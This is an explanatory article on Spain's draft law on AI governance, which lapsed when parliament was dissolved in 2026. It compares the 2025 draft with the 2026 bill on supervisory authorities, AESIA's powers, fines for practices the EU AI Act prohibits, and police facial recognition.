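# Spain's draft law on the good use and governance of artificial intelligence

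## What the draft law was for and why it never took effect

Spain's draft law for the good use and governance of artificial intelligence (*anteproyecto de ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial*) was meant to establish supervisors, procedures and penalties for the European Union's AI Act in Spain. The Council of Ministers, the Spanish cabinet, approved it on 11 March 2025 and sent a revised version to parliament as a bill in May 2026. On 5 October 2026 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election, and the bill lapsed when parliament dissolved. As of early December 2026, Spain lacks the national rules that the Act requires each member state to add. The Act still applies there, because an EU regulation binds companies and public bodies in every member state without a national law.

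### What the AI Act regulates and what it leaves to member states

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for AI that could do more harm. It bans some uses outright, known as prohibited practices, such as social scoring and techniques that manipulate people into harmful decisions. Companies and public bodies may sell and use high-risk systems, but under strict duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some systems are high-risk because of the field they are used in, such as hiring, education, border control or the courts (Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys (Annex I).

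The transparency duties are lighter. People talking to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine, and anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake (an image, recording or video that would falsely appear authentic) must disclose that AI was used. Most other AI, such as spam filters, carries almost no duties.

All these rules bind operators, the Act's term for those who supply or use AI systems. The main operators are providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Deployers use a system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

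The bans took effect in February 2025 and most of the transparency duties in August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for the fields in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Member states are largely responsible for enforcement, according to a dossier on the Spanish bill that the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house, compiled for deputies (August 2026). Each state must name at least one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market or in use and acts against breaches. These authorities must be independent and have enough money, staff and equipment, and every two years the state must report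 on their resources to the European Commission. Each state must also run a regulatory sandbox, in which developers test AI systems under official supervision before selling them, or share one with other states.

The Act sets the maximum fines and the general principles for penalties. Each member state decides who imposes the fines, by what procedure, and how inspections work. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and set their penalties. In Spain, setting penalties requires an act of parliament, because the constitution lets the authorities punish only conduct that the law already defines as an infringement.

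That was the core of the Spanish text. According to its preamble, the bill (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026) would also have governed the sandboxes and promoted good use of AI in the central state administration. It left out what EU law reserves to the Commission, notably the supervision of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. It also distinguished offences against market rules, which the AI Act defines, from the harm that people do with AI, which other laws continue to cover. An employer who used an AI tool to discriminate between applicants would therefore still have to answer for it under employment law, whatever happened under the AI Act.

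### Fourteen months between two approvals

A law proposed by the Spanish government begins as an *anteproyecto* (draft law), which the Council of Ministers approves in a first reading. The ministry in charge then invites public comments and collects opinions from other state bodies. After the ministry revises the text, the Council approves it again and sends it to the Congress of Deputies as a *proyecto de ley* (bill). A committee of the Congress examines the bill and the parties' amendments, and the full chamber votes. The text then goes to the Senate, which can amend or reject it, but the Congress makes the final decision.

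Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, presented the draft law after the cabinet meeting of 11 March 2025. He described AI as a powerful tool that could improve people's lives or spread falsehoods and attack democracy, and warned that anyone could fall victim to a deepfake. The government put the draft on the urgent track.

The public hearing ran from 18 to 26 March, a total of seven working days. Spanish law normally requires fifteen and allows a minimum of seven when a text is urgent. In that time, a company or consumer group that wanted to comment had to study 37 articles and compare them with an EU regulation of 113 articles and thirteen annexes. The government had a fair reason for haste, since the EU deadline was less than five months away. The short hearing is harder to defend in hindsight, because ministers approved the revised text only on 26 May 2026, fourteen months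 after the hearing closed and almost ten months after the deadline. A second week of hearings would have made no difference to that delay.

Sánchez came close to admitting that the response to AI was late when he presented a government AI plan called IA360 in September 2026. He said that the challenge of AI was a matter for right now and that it felt as if "we are arriving a little late" (González Senosiain, 2026, *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*). He was talking about AI in general, and the bill was by then before the Congress.

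The draft law of 2025 had 37 articles in four chapters, and the bill of 2026 had 41 in five. Both divided supervision among several bodies, with the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) at the centre. The main change in form was from an ordinary law to an organic law, the type that the constitution requires for matters such as fundamental rights and elections.

An ordinary law passes the Congress with more votes for than against, however many deputies are absent. An organic law needs an absolute majority, at least 176 of the 350 deputies, in a final vote on the whole text. The Congress can also let a committee pass an ordinary law without a vote of the full chamber, but the constitution rules this out for organic laws. The revised text was therefore harder to pass than the first version would have been, and it began the parliamentary process more than a year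 later.

### Four months in the Congress

On 8 June 2026 the Bureau of the Congress, the body that runs its business, referred the bill to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation. The official bulletin published the text on 12 June, and the Bureau gave the parties fifteen working days, until 30 June, to table amendments.

Parliament had little time to pass the draft law. The Congress holds its ordinary sessions from September to December and from February to June, and the period for amendments ended on the last day before the summer break. The autumn session began only about five weeks before the dissolution. Even with goodwill on all sides, a committee would have struggled to negotiate an organic law of 41 articles in that time, and the Senate would still have had to consider it.

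The EU rules also changed while the bill was pending. Ministers had settled its text in May, and the deadline for amendments was 30 June, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, dates from 8 July. The deputies would have had to check the bill against the amended Act before passing it. Germany's parliament had dealt with the same problem in advance. According to the Congreso de los Diputados dossier, a Bundestag committee reported in June that the German law already took account of the coming changes.

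The bill's progress ended when parliament was dissolved for an election. On 2 October the Congress voted down two government decrees on housing rents, with the conservative People's Party (PP), the far-right party Vox and the Catalan separatists of Junts all voting against. Three days later Sánchez announced an election for 29 November. The cabinet approved the dissolution decree that morning, as González Senosiain recounts, and it took effect on publication the next day. Nothing suggests that the AI bill played any part in the decision. But as an organic law the bill needed 176 votes, and a government that had lost the rent votes could not count on getting them, so the bill might have failed even without an autumn election.

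Under the standing orders of the Congress, nearly all pending business lapses on dissolution. *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026), published by the public broadcaster RTVE, puts the regulation of AI first in its summary of what parliament would no longer approve. In *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), the transparency organisation Civio counted 89 government bills and 220 proposals from other sources, such as parliamentary groups and regional parliaments, that lapse. It identified four of these 309 texts as on the verge of approval, among them a ban on conversion therapies. Many of the other 305, which include the AI bill, had sat in committee for months or even years while the period for amendments stayed open. Parliament had held the AI bill for barely four months, and the government had taken more than three times as long to get from the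 first approval to the second.

The dissolution also conflicted with what Sánchez had been arguing. On 1 October, at a forum in La Toja, he had rejected self-regulation by technology companies and called for legal obligations and government supervision. In the speech announcing the election, he gave AI one sentence, lasting about five seconds, and described it as something still to come. González Senosiain objects that AI is already used in employment contracts and public administration, and that the bill meant to govern it expired because of the decision Sánchez was announcing.

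### Other member states were late too

Spain's delay looks less unusual when compared with its neighbours. Of the four other countries covered in the Congreso de los Diputados dossier, only Germany had a finished law by August 2026 that both named the authorities and set the penalties. Germany's law dates from 28 July 2026, almost a year after the EU deadline.

Ireland named its authorities by regulation in July 2025, just before the deadline. A separate bill to create an independent AI Office and set penalties reached the Irish parliament on 24 June 2026, two weeks after Spain's bill appeared in the official bulletin, and was still pending in August.

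Italy's general AI law dates from 23 September 2025. It sets out principles for research, development and use, but leaves it to later government decrees to adapt Italian rules to the AI Act. On 10 June 2026 the government approved a draft decree on the powers of the national authorities, and on 3 July it sent the draft to both chambers of parliament for their opinion. In France, the Senate had approved a clause that would let the government adopt the necessary measures itself. The clause was part of a long bill adapting French law to EU rules in areas from energy to fishing, and that bill was still in progress.

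The Irish approach of naming authorities first and legislating on fines afterwards leaves at least part of the structure in place if the second step fails. Spain put both into one draft law, along with the sandboxes and the rules for its own administration, so neither the designations nor the penalties took effect. Spain did already have AESIA, which has had its own statute since August 2023.

### The election and the prospects of a new law

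The PP won the election of 29 November with 133 seats, ahead of Sánchez's Socialist Party (PSOE) with 116 and Vox with 52, according to EcoAvant's *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026). That gives the PP and Vox 185 seats together, though Inquisitr's *Pedro Sánchez quits as Socialist leader* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of 184. Both totals exceed the 176 needed to pass an organic law. The result points to a government led by the PP's Alberto Núñez Feijóo with Vox's support. If the two parties agreed on an organic law on AI, they could pass it through the Congress without other parties' votes, which Sánchez's government could not do.

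It is less clear how much the parties want one. The programmes of the PP, the PSOE and Vox all mention AI, according to the news agency Europa Press in *¿Cómo abordan la IA los partidos en sus programa electorales?* (2026). But in a column for the newspaper *Público*, *PP y Vox apenas abordan la IA en sus programas del 29N*, Bollero (2026) wrote that the two right-wing parties barely touched the subject and did not seem especially worried about its effect on workers. El Salto's *La IA, gran ausente en los debates televisados y programas electorales* (2026) criticises all the parties, arguing that AI was largely missing from the televised debates and that they treated it as a market product to regulate or tax, without discussing who should own the technology.

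The most systematic comparison of the party programmes is *Què proposen els partits del 29-N per a la IA* (2026), from the Catalan-language site Ciberpoder.net. It covers the programmes of the ten main candidacies, 845 pages in all, and counts 516 proposals. The count includes proposals on social media, data and digital rights as well as AI, and it mixes concrete pledges with statements of intent. The article leads with pledges about children. The PP would keep anyone under 14 off social networks and require parental consent up to 16, and the PSOE would set the minimum age at 16. A party can make such pledges without having a firm view on who should supervise a hiring algorithm.

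Spanish law bars a caretaker government from sending bills to parliament, and Sánchez, who resigned as Socialist leader on 30 November, remains caretaker prime minister until the new parliament replaces him. Once in office, Feijóo's ministers could approve the lapsed text again as it stands, rewrite it around the Digital Omnibus, or follow Ireland and name the authorities first. Civio notes that a lapsed text returns to debate only if someone tables it again, and that it must then go through every parliamentary stage from the beginning.

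## Which authorities would supervise AI, and what AESIA could do

AESIA had the widest remit of the supervisors named in the two versions of the Spanish text. Bodies that already oversee banks, insurers, courts, personal data or product safety would have supervised AI systems in their own fields. According to the bill's preamble, AI systems are so varied and complex that each field needs a supervisor with expertise in that field. The AI Act left Spain little choice in some areas. For instance, it generally assigns supervision of AI in regulated products to the authorities that already check those products.

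### Who would supervise what

The table compares Article 6 of the draft law, the *Anteproyecto de ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza* from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, with Articles 4 and 5 and the separate elections clause of the bill that the Congreso de los Diputados published in June 2026. The notifying authority in the last row comes from Article 4 of each text. The AEPD is the Spanish Data Protection Agency, which would have shared its tasks with the regional data protection authorities. The CGPJ is the General Council of the Judiciary, the governing body of Spain's judges.

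| Field | Draft law (2025) | Bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned: manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, inferring emotions at work or school | AESIA | AESIA |
| Banned: scraping images to build facial recognition databases | AESIA | AEPD |
| Banned: using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion | AEPD | AEPD |
| Banned: predicting crimes from profiling alone; live facial recognition by police in public, outside the permitted exceptions | AEPD | CGPJ |
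| High-risk biometrics in ordinary use | AESIA | AEPD; AESIA for emotion recognition |
| Infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services | AESIA | AESIA |
| Law enforcement | AEPD | CGPJ |
| Migration, asylum and borders | AEPD | AEPD |
| Courts | CGPJ's data protection directorate | CGPJ |
| Elections | Central Electoral Board | AESIA, after a reform of the agency |
| Credit scoring | Bank of Spain and the securities regulator (CNMV) | The same |
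| Life and health insurance | Directorate General for Insurance and Pension Funds | The same |
| AI in regulated products | Existing product authorities | The same, but AESIA for radio equipment |
| Transparency duties | AESIA | AESIA |
| Notifying authority | The ministry's Directorate General for AI | The same, but existing bodies for regulated products |

The first change concerns biometrics. Under the draft law, AESIA would have supervised a system that scans the faces of shopping centre visitors to find people the centre has banned. The bill gives that role to the AEPD because the agency specialises in the field. AESIA remains responsible for emotion recognition systems, except at borders and in police or court work.

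The bill moved supervision of police AI from the AEPD to the CGPJ, the judges' governing body. In a legal report on an intermediate version of the text, the AEPD (2026) had asked the government to reconsider the agency's role in criminal matters, because the CGPJ and the public prosecutor's office supervise data processing for judicial purposes. The bill went further than that argument requires, because the CGPJ would also have supervised AI that police may use to assess someone's risk of offending long before a case reaches a judge.

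The draft law assigned supervision of AI systems meant to influence elections or voters to the Central Electoral Board, the body of judges and professors that oversees Spanish elections. The bill assigned it to AESIA instead, along with supervision of biometric systems used in democratic processes. Software that only helps a party organise its campaign did not count as a system meant to influence elections or voters.

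Both texts made the ministry's AI directorate the notifying authority, with help from ENAC, the national accreditation body.

### AESIA's powers

AESIA is older than the AI Act. Spain's budget law for 2022 authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency, according to the preamble to the agency's statute (BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023)). A law on start-ups from December 2022 then authorised its creation. The two AI texts would have given the existing agency specific powers.

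As Spain's single contact point, AESIA would have dealt with the European Commission and other member states on behalf of all the supervisors. It would have kept their contact details online and compiled Spain's reports to the Commission, including annual ones on fines and prohibited practices. The draft law gave AESIA this role but did not list the duties. The AEPD recommended adding a list, and the bill included one.

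Every market surveillance authority could have inspected in its own field, using powers from a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance to demand documents, enter business premises and take samples. AESIA's civil servants would have been agents of public authority during inspections. In Spanish law, facts such officials record in writing count as proof unless disproved. An authority could also have required laboratory tests, and under the bill the provider would have paid for them if they revealed a breach.

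AESIA could also have helped other supervisors under written agreements. The draft law allowed this help to include processing cases and exercising public powers. The bill limited help with cases to ancillary tasks, and it allowed support with public powers only where this did not affect the other authority's independence or specialisation.

AESIA could have temporarily taken over AI supervision from a product authority that lacked the money, staff or technical means to do it. If the authority for toys had nobody able to test a talking doll, for example, it could have notified AESIA, which would have handled supervision, inspection and penalties until the toy authority was ready. Both texts contained this rule, and its weakness was that AESIA could step in only after the other authority reported its own shortcomings. An authority that neglected AI could therefore have kept responsibility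 for supervising it.

AESIA would have chaired a joint commission of supervisors, but the bill reduced its influence there. Its decisions would not have bound the CGPJ or independent authorities such as the AEPD. The draft law allowed AESIA to adopt measures itself after a serious incident, in collaboration with the other authorities, while the bill allowed it only to propose, promote or coordinate them. Both texts required an authority to consult any other authority whose field its decision might affect, and the bill gave the consulted authority ten working days to reply.

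AESIA would also have run the regulatory sandbox that the AI Act requires and given legal guidance to the developers in it. Other supervisors could have opened sandboxes in their own fields. The bill limited this right to the authorities that apply the AI Act, so that companies would not receive advice in the sandbox that an inspector later contradicted. The bill also dropped the draft law's requirement that AESIA report on each additional sandbox before it opened, but the authority in charge still had to show that it had enough resources.

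### A complaint about a hiring system

Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or company to complain about a breach. For example, a job applicant could complain if a company rejected her minutes after she uploaded her CV and she suspected that software had ranked the candidates and that nobody could check or correct the result. The Act requires providers to design hiring systems for human oversight and employers to assign someone to oversee them.

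Under the bill, a person could complain about the use of AI in hiring through a single window run by AESIA. AESIA would handle the complaint itself because hiring falls within its remit. If the complaint were about a bank's credit scoring, AESIA would have ten working days to forward it to the Bank of Spain.

AESIA could then ask her for more information, inspect the system, order the company to correct it, or close the complaint, giving its reasons. If it saw signs of an infringement, it could open a penalty case, perhaps after a preliminary inquiry into the facts and who was responsible. In this example, that might be the employer, the software developer or both. AESIA could demand information from them. If it had no other way to identify the responsible party, it could get the necessary data from the tax and social security authorities.

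AESIA would open a case by formal decision, even if a complaint had prompted it. It would then have eighteen months to decide on a serious or very serious infringement and nine months on a minor one. If it missed the deadline, the case would expire, though AESIA could open a new one within the limitation period.

Filing a complaint would not make the applicant a party to the case, with the right to see the file and submit arguments. She could still try to join it on general grounds, by showing that the outcome affected her rights or legitimate interests. The bill kept this restriction from the draft law.

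The bill did narrow their role in other ways. Under the draft law, AESIA would have run an anonymous electronic mailbox. Within ten working days of receiving a report, it would have had to decide, with reasons, whether to open a case or pass the information to another authority. The bill had no such mailbox, and its ten-day limit covered only the forwarding of complaints, so AESIA would have had no fixed deadline for deciding whether to open a case. The draft law also let the supervisor set the compensation an offender owed for damage. The bill left out that power, so an applicant who wanted compensation might have had to sue for it.

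The applicant also could not rely on the high-risk duties until December 2027, because their postponement covers tools used in employment, as de la Serna (2026) notes in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*. A complaint about missing human oversight would therefore fail for now, but one about software that infers employees' emotions could succeed on the substance, because the ban on such software already applies.

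An employee who reported their own company would have had more protection. The bill applied Spain's 2023 whistleblower law, which protects whistleblowers' identity and prohibits retaliation, to people who learn of AI Act breaches through their work and report them through the official channels. The Independent Authority for Whistleblower Protection, or its regional counterpart, would have been responsible for protecting them.

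### The dispute over independence and overlapping supervisors

The AI Act requires all supervisors to be independent, but it sets a higher standard for those that oversee AI in law enforcement, borders, courts and elections. Article 74.8 requires these supervisors to be data protection authorities or other bodies that meet the same conditions. Their members may not take instructions from anyone, and the government may not dismiss them at will.

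AESIA has its own legal personality and manages its own affairs, but it belongs to the digital ministry. According to AESIA's *Información Institucional*, it comes under the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. The directorate that drafts Spain's AI rules is in the same department.

The draft law avoided the question of AESIA's independence by keeping the agency out of the four sensitive fields. The bill put AESIA in charge of supervising election systems, so it had to make the agency more independent. The government would have had to start changing AESIA's legal form within six months of the law's entry into force. The new rules were to protect the agency from instructions by any public or private body, give its directors fixed terms and limit the grounds for dismissing them. AESIA would not have taken on election systems until those rules were in force.

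This condition was a safeguard, but the binding text only required the government to begin the change within six months, whereas the preamble presents six months as the limit for completing it. If the change needed a new law, parliament could have taken years to pass it or rejected it. The bill also didn't specify which legal form AESIA would take.

In the meantime, it would have been unclear who supervised AI aimed at voters, because the Central Electoral Board no longer had the task and AESIA did not have it yet. A general clause made AESIA responsible for anything the bill did not assign, but using that clause here would have defeated the purpose of the delay.

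The AEPD feared that the law would undermine its existing independent status. In its impact assessment, the government had put the budgetary cost at zero, arguing that other supervisors could rely on agreements with AESIA for technical work. The AEPD objected that such agreements were unsuitable for an independent authority and would leave out much of the work, such as handling complaints, recording incidents and withdrawing products. It estimated that it needed €3 million for an AI department with 31 posts and seven support posts, plus €450,000 for duties added in the later version. It argued that without this money, Spain would break the AI Act's rule that supervisors must have adequate resources. The bill's limits on AESIA's help answered the objection about independence, but the bill provided no money for the new posts.

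The AEPD had more success with another objection. The AI Act requires the market surveillance authority itself to certify certain high-risk systems introduced by police, immigration or asylum authorities. The intermediate version would have let the ministry's AI directorate supervise and punish the AEPD in that role, but the bill ruled this out.

The overlap between supervisors was harder to resolve. A hiring system can concern AESIA under the AI Act, the AEPD under data protection law and the Labour Inspectorate under employment law. The government's presentation, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (La Moncloa, 2026), described AESIA as a referee and stressed that Spain would use existing sector authorities instead of creating a new network. That would have saved money and drawn on those authorities' experience. But AESIA could not have settled a disagreement with the AEPD or the CGPJ, because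 the joint commission's decisions did not bind either body.

The bill would have kept AI used against tax fraud secret from bodies outside the tax administration where disclosure could weaken tax enforcement, though it allowed the publication of general information. AEDAF, the Spanish association of tax advisers, accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but warned that the wording could shut out AESIA, the AEPD and even the courts. The association had good reason to ask for clearer wording, because the bill made no explicit exception for supervisors or judges.

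### What AESIA can do today

*España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (El Plural, September 2026) reported that AESIA had held full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. Both the date and the amount come from the AI Act, whose rules on penalties began to apply that month and whose highest fixed ceiling is €35 million. But the Act leaves the power to fine to national law, unlike EU data protection law, which gives supervisors that power directly.

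The bill's preamble contradicts El Plural's claim. According to the preamble, both penalties and the power to impose them must come from a law. The bill that would have assigned that power has lapsed. AESIA's statute gives the agency administrative powers in general terms, but it cannot grant the power to impose penalties because it is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. AESIA's August 2025 resolution delegating powers (BOE's *Resolución de 25 de agosto de 2025* (2025)) refers to the general laws on the public sector and administrative procedure, but these do not define breaches of the AI Act. A company that AESIA fined under the AI Act today would therefore have strong grounds to ask a court to annul the fine.

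AESIA's authority to carry out compulsory inspections is also doubtful. The draft law's preamble described the penalty rules as the legal basis that authorities needed to supervise and inspect. Since August 2026 people have had the right to complain under Article 85, but no Spanish law has designated AESIA to handle their complaints.

The agency can still give advice, run training and prepare for a larger role. On 25 August 2026 the cabinet allowed it to sign contracts and agreements worth about €6.7 million from 2026 to 2028, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). The largest items are €2.25 million for management support and €2 million for agreements on university chairs in AI. Another €1.5 million is for setting up and running a sandbox in 2027 and 2028, and €100,000 is for case-management software in 2027.

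## How prohibited uses of AI would be punished

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned eight uses of AI throughout the EU since 2 February 2025. The Spanish draft law would have left those bans unchanged and set penalties for breaking them and for breaching the Act's other duties.

### The eight banned practices

The Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems that:

- manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, causing them significant harm
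- cause similar harm by exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation
- score people on their behaviour or personal traits, leading to unjustified bad treatment
- predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- collect facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
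- use biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, outside narrow exceptions.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 added two more bans, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

*El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025), a government press release, illustrates the first ban with a chatbot that identifies people addicted to gambling and uses subliminal techniques to draw them onto a betting site. It illustrates the second with an AI toy that encourages children to complete challenges that could seriously injure them.

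The press release said that fines for prohibited practices would be possible from 2 August 2025, but that depended on parliament passing the law. Even if the bill had passed later, it could not have punished earlier conduct, because Spain's constitution forbids retroactive penalties. A betting site that used a prohibited chatbot in 2025 and switched it off before the law took effect could not have been fined under it.

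### The scale of fines

The draft law from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública and the bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados both classed infringements as very serious, serious or minor. The table compares Article 13 of the draft law and Article 30 of the bill with Article 99 of the AI Act. The percentages refer to a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year and replace the fixed sums when they give a higher ceiling.

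| Infringement | AI Act | Draft law (2025) | Bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious: prohibited practices | Up to €35 million or 7% | €7,500,001 to €35 million, or 2% to 7% | Up to €35 million or 7% |
| Very serious: high-risk systems | Up to €15 million or 3% | €7,500,001 to €15 million, or 2% to 3% | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| Serious | Up to €15 million or 3% for most duties; €7.5 million or 1% for false or incomplete information | €500,001 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% |
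| Minor | No separate level | €6,000 to €500,000, or 0.5% to 1% | Up to €500,000 or 0.5% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | The lower of the two ceilings | The lower figure may apply | The lower figure may apply |

If a betting company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion ran the gambling chatbot, the maximum fine under all three texts would be €140 million, because 7% of its turnover is more than €35 million. The draft law would also have required a fine of at least 2% of turnover, or €40 million. Under the bill, the supervisor could have chosen any amount up to the maximum.

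If the maker of the dangerous toy were a small firm with a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €140,000, because the lower figure applies. The minimum under the draft law would have been €40,000. Under both Spanish texts, the fine "may" follow the lower figure, whereas the Act makes this compulsory. EU law takes precedence, so a court would probably have applied the Act's rule, but the Spanish wording could have worried small firms unnecessarily.

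The main argument for minimum fines is that they stop a supervisor from fining a large company only a token sum, and the main objection is that they can be out of proportion to a small breach. The draft law classed a missing CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU rules, as a minor infringement. If the company with a turnover of €2 billion had sold a high-risk system without the mark, its fine would have been at least €10 million, even if the system was safe. The bill removed that problem by setting no minimum, but it also made fines harder to predict. AESIA, the AEPD and the CGPJ would each have punished some of the prohibited practices. All three had to weigh the same list of factors, but the bill did not say how much each factor should count.

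The draft law also exceeded the EU ceiling on fines in one case. It treated a deficient answer to a supervisor's second request for information as a serious infringement, with a fine of 1% to 2% of turnover for large companies. The EU AI Act caps fines for incomplete information at 1%. The bill corrected this by lowering the maximum fine for serious infringements to 1%.

For most other breaches, the bill set much lower maximum fines than the Act. Slides from La Moncloa listed a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover for high-risk systems, but under the bill only failure to report a serious incident could be fined that much. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion that used a hiring system without proper human oversight could have been fined up to €20 million, compared with €60 million under the Act.

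The draft law made any breach of an operator's duties a minor infringement if no other article covered it. The bill dropped that general clause, so some breaches would have had no penalty. For example, its list of infringements left out the duty to tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Spanish employment law separately gives those representatives a right to information about algorithms that affect working conditions.

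The two versions also differed on corporate groups. The draft law based the maximum fine on the whole group's turnover, so that a large company could not reduce its fine by acting through a small subsidiary. The bill referred only to the offending company's turnover and did not specify whether that included the group.

### From investigation to fine

A supervisor could have stopped a dangerous system before deciding whether to fine anyone. Both texts allowed proportionate provisional measures at any point after a case opened. In an emergency, the supervisor could also have imposed them before opening a case, for up to three months. AESIA could have ordered the betting company to change the chatbot, disable it or warn its users. If the system helped run critical infrastructure such as a power grid, the bill required the supervisor to first consult the national centre that protects it.

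The supervisor had to open a case within five years of a very serious infringement, three years of a serious one and one year of a minor one. If the infringement was continuous, the period ran from the date it ended.

If the facts might also amount to a crime, the supervisor had to send them to the courts and suspend its own case until the courts had finished theirs. If the courts punished the offender, the supervisor could not punish the same offender again for the same facts on the same legal grounds. If the courts found no crime, the supervisor could resume its case but had to accept the facts the courts had established.

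In setting a fine, the supervisor would have considered how many people the system affected, how much harm they suffered and how much the company gained. It would also have considered the company's size and any fines from other authorities for the same conduct. It would have been more lenient with a company that reported the breach itself, cooperated and helped those affected, and harsher if the breach was intentional or persistent.

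The draft law was stricter with repeat offenders than the bill, which treated repetition only as a factor in setting the fine. Under the draft law, a second serious infringement of the same kind within two years of a penalty counted as very serious, and a second minor infringement counted as serious.

Companies could reduce a fine by admitting responsibility and by paying before the final decision. The draft law took 20% off for each step, or 25% for small and medium-sized firms. The bill gave every company 25% for each, so a company that took both steps paid half the fine. In return, the company had to give up any administrative appeal. If it later challenged the fine in court, the bill required it to repay the discount.

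A company that broke one of the bans could settle for much less under the bill than under the draft law. If AESIA had proposed a fine of €100 million for the gambling chatbot, the company could have settled for €50 million under the bill but would have paid €80 million under the draft law. The draft law gave the early-payment discount only when a fine was the sole penalty, and a company that broke a ban would also lose the use of its system.

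The government described the discounts as part of giving correction priority over punishment (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana*, 2026). Early payment saves the authorities time and litigation, but it does not correct anything. The bill did more to encourage correction by letting companies of any size avoid a fine for a minor infringement if they admitted responsibility and fixed the problem on time. They would instead receive a formal warning, which AESIA would not publish.

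The draft law had offered a similar arrangement only to small and medium-sized firms, but it covered serious infringements as well as minor ones. The firms also had to pay for any damage. Under the draft law, but not the bill, a start-up that sold a high-risk system without a proper quality management system could have avoided a fine by correcting the fault.

A company that ignored an order to correct a breach would have faced further fines, each up to 10% of the original fine. The supervisor would have had to allow at least a month before imposing the first, and could have repeated the fines until the company complied.

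### The "right of disconnection"

In March 2025 the government announced what it called a new digital right, the provisional withdrawal of AI systems that had caused a serious incident. The draft law's preamble called it a right of disconnection or withdrawal, presented it as new in the EU, and gave the example of a person who reports that an AI system has caused a relative's death. The preamble also compared it to the right to be forgotten, which lets people ask search engines to remove certain links about them.

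The draft law's articles required the supervisor to order an AI system's withdrawal, disconnection or prohibition, in addition to a fine, for any prohibited practice and for any infringement in which the system had caused a serious incident. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The articles did not give a relative of someone who died the right to have the system switched off. The relative could report the death, but doing so would not have made them a party to the case.

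Supervisors already had the power to take dangerous products off the market under the 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, as the preamble acknowledged. The draft law added an obligation to use that power as part of the penalty.

The bill removed that obligation and the reference to a right. It allowed a supervisor to withdraw or disconnect a system in the same two situations, but only after explaining why the system posed an unacceptable or serious risk to people. The procedure did not apply to products for which EU safety law already provided an equivalent one. Systems could still be withdrawn provisionally while a case was in progress.

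The change made sense for serious incidents. If a hospital had ignored the instructions for a diagnostic system and a patient had died as a result, the draft law could have forced the supervisor to disconnect software that worked properly when used as instructed. The change is harder to justify for prohibited practices, because no company may continue them anyway. It also mattered most for small firms, since a maximum fine of €140,000 may not deter the maker of a popular toy, but losing the product probably would.

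### Facial recognition by the police

The AI Act generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but each country can permit three exceptions in its own law. These let the police use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes.

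The draft law would have allowed all three. Its annex listed sixteen types of crime, from terrorism and murder to environmental crime and sabotage, if they carried a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to the preamble, the government had started with every crime that the Act allows a country to list so that it could later remove any it considered unacceptable to include in Spain.

The police would have needed permission from an administrative court for each use. Their request had to name the people they were looking for, define the area and explain why the search was necessary. Permission could last up to a month, with extensions if needed. The court had 48 hours to decide, and if it did not reply in that time, the request counted as refused. In an emergency the police could start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the court refused, they had to stop at once and delete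 the results.

A camera used to find one suspect has to scan the face of everyone who walks past. The draft law would have required the deletion of other people's data and restricted the use of any results to the investigation in question, but it would not have limited the number of people scanned. The choice of court was also open to question, because in Spain investigating judges in the criminal courts normally authorise phone taps and similar measures, and they know the investigation as an administrative court does not.

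The bill removed the whole chapter, with no reason given in the preamble. This did not legalise live facial recognition, because the Act requires a national law before police can use the exceptions. Without the chapter, police could not have used them unless parliament passed another law.

The bill kept penalties for police who used the technology without permission or beyond the terms of that permission, although it no longer named a court that could give it. The bill was also inconsistent about the seriousness of use outside the exceptions. Article 14 classed it as very serious, as the draft law had done, while Article 21 classed it as serious. Under the bill's general rule for overlapping infringements, the heavier penalty would have applied. The difference would have had little effect on a police force, because public bodies did not pay fines.

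The bill was more lenient about searches of recorded footage, for which the AI Act also requires authorisation. It made failing to request authorisation a minor infringement, whereas under the draft law even a delay of more than 72 hours was a serious one.

These penalties are part of the reason the bill had to be an organic law. Two of the three provisions with that status concerned penalties for biometric identification, and the third was the clause on elections.

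### Warnings for public bodies

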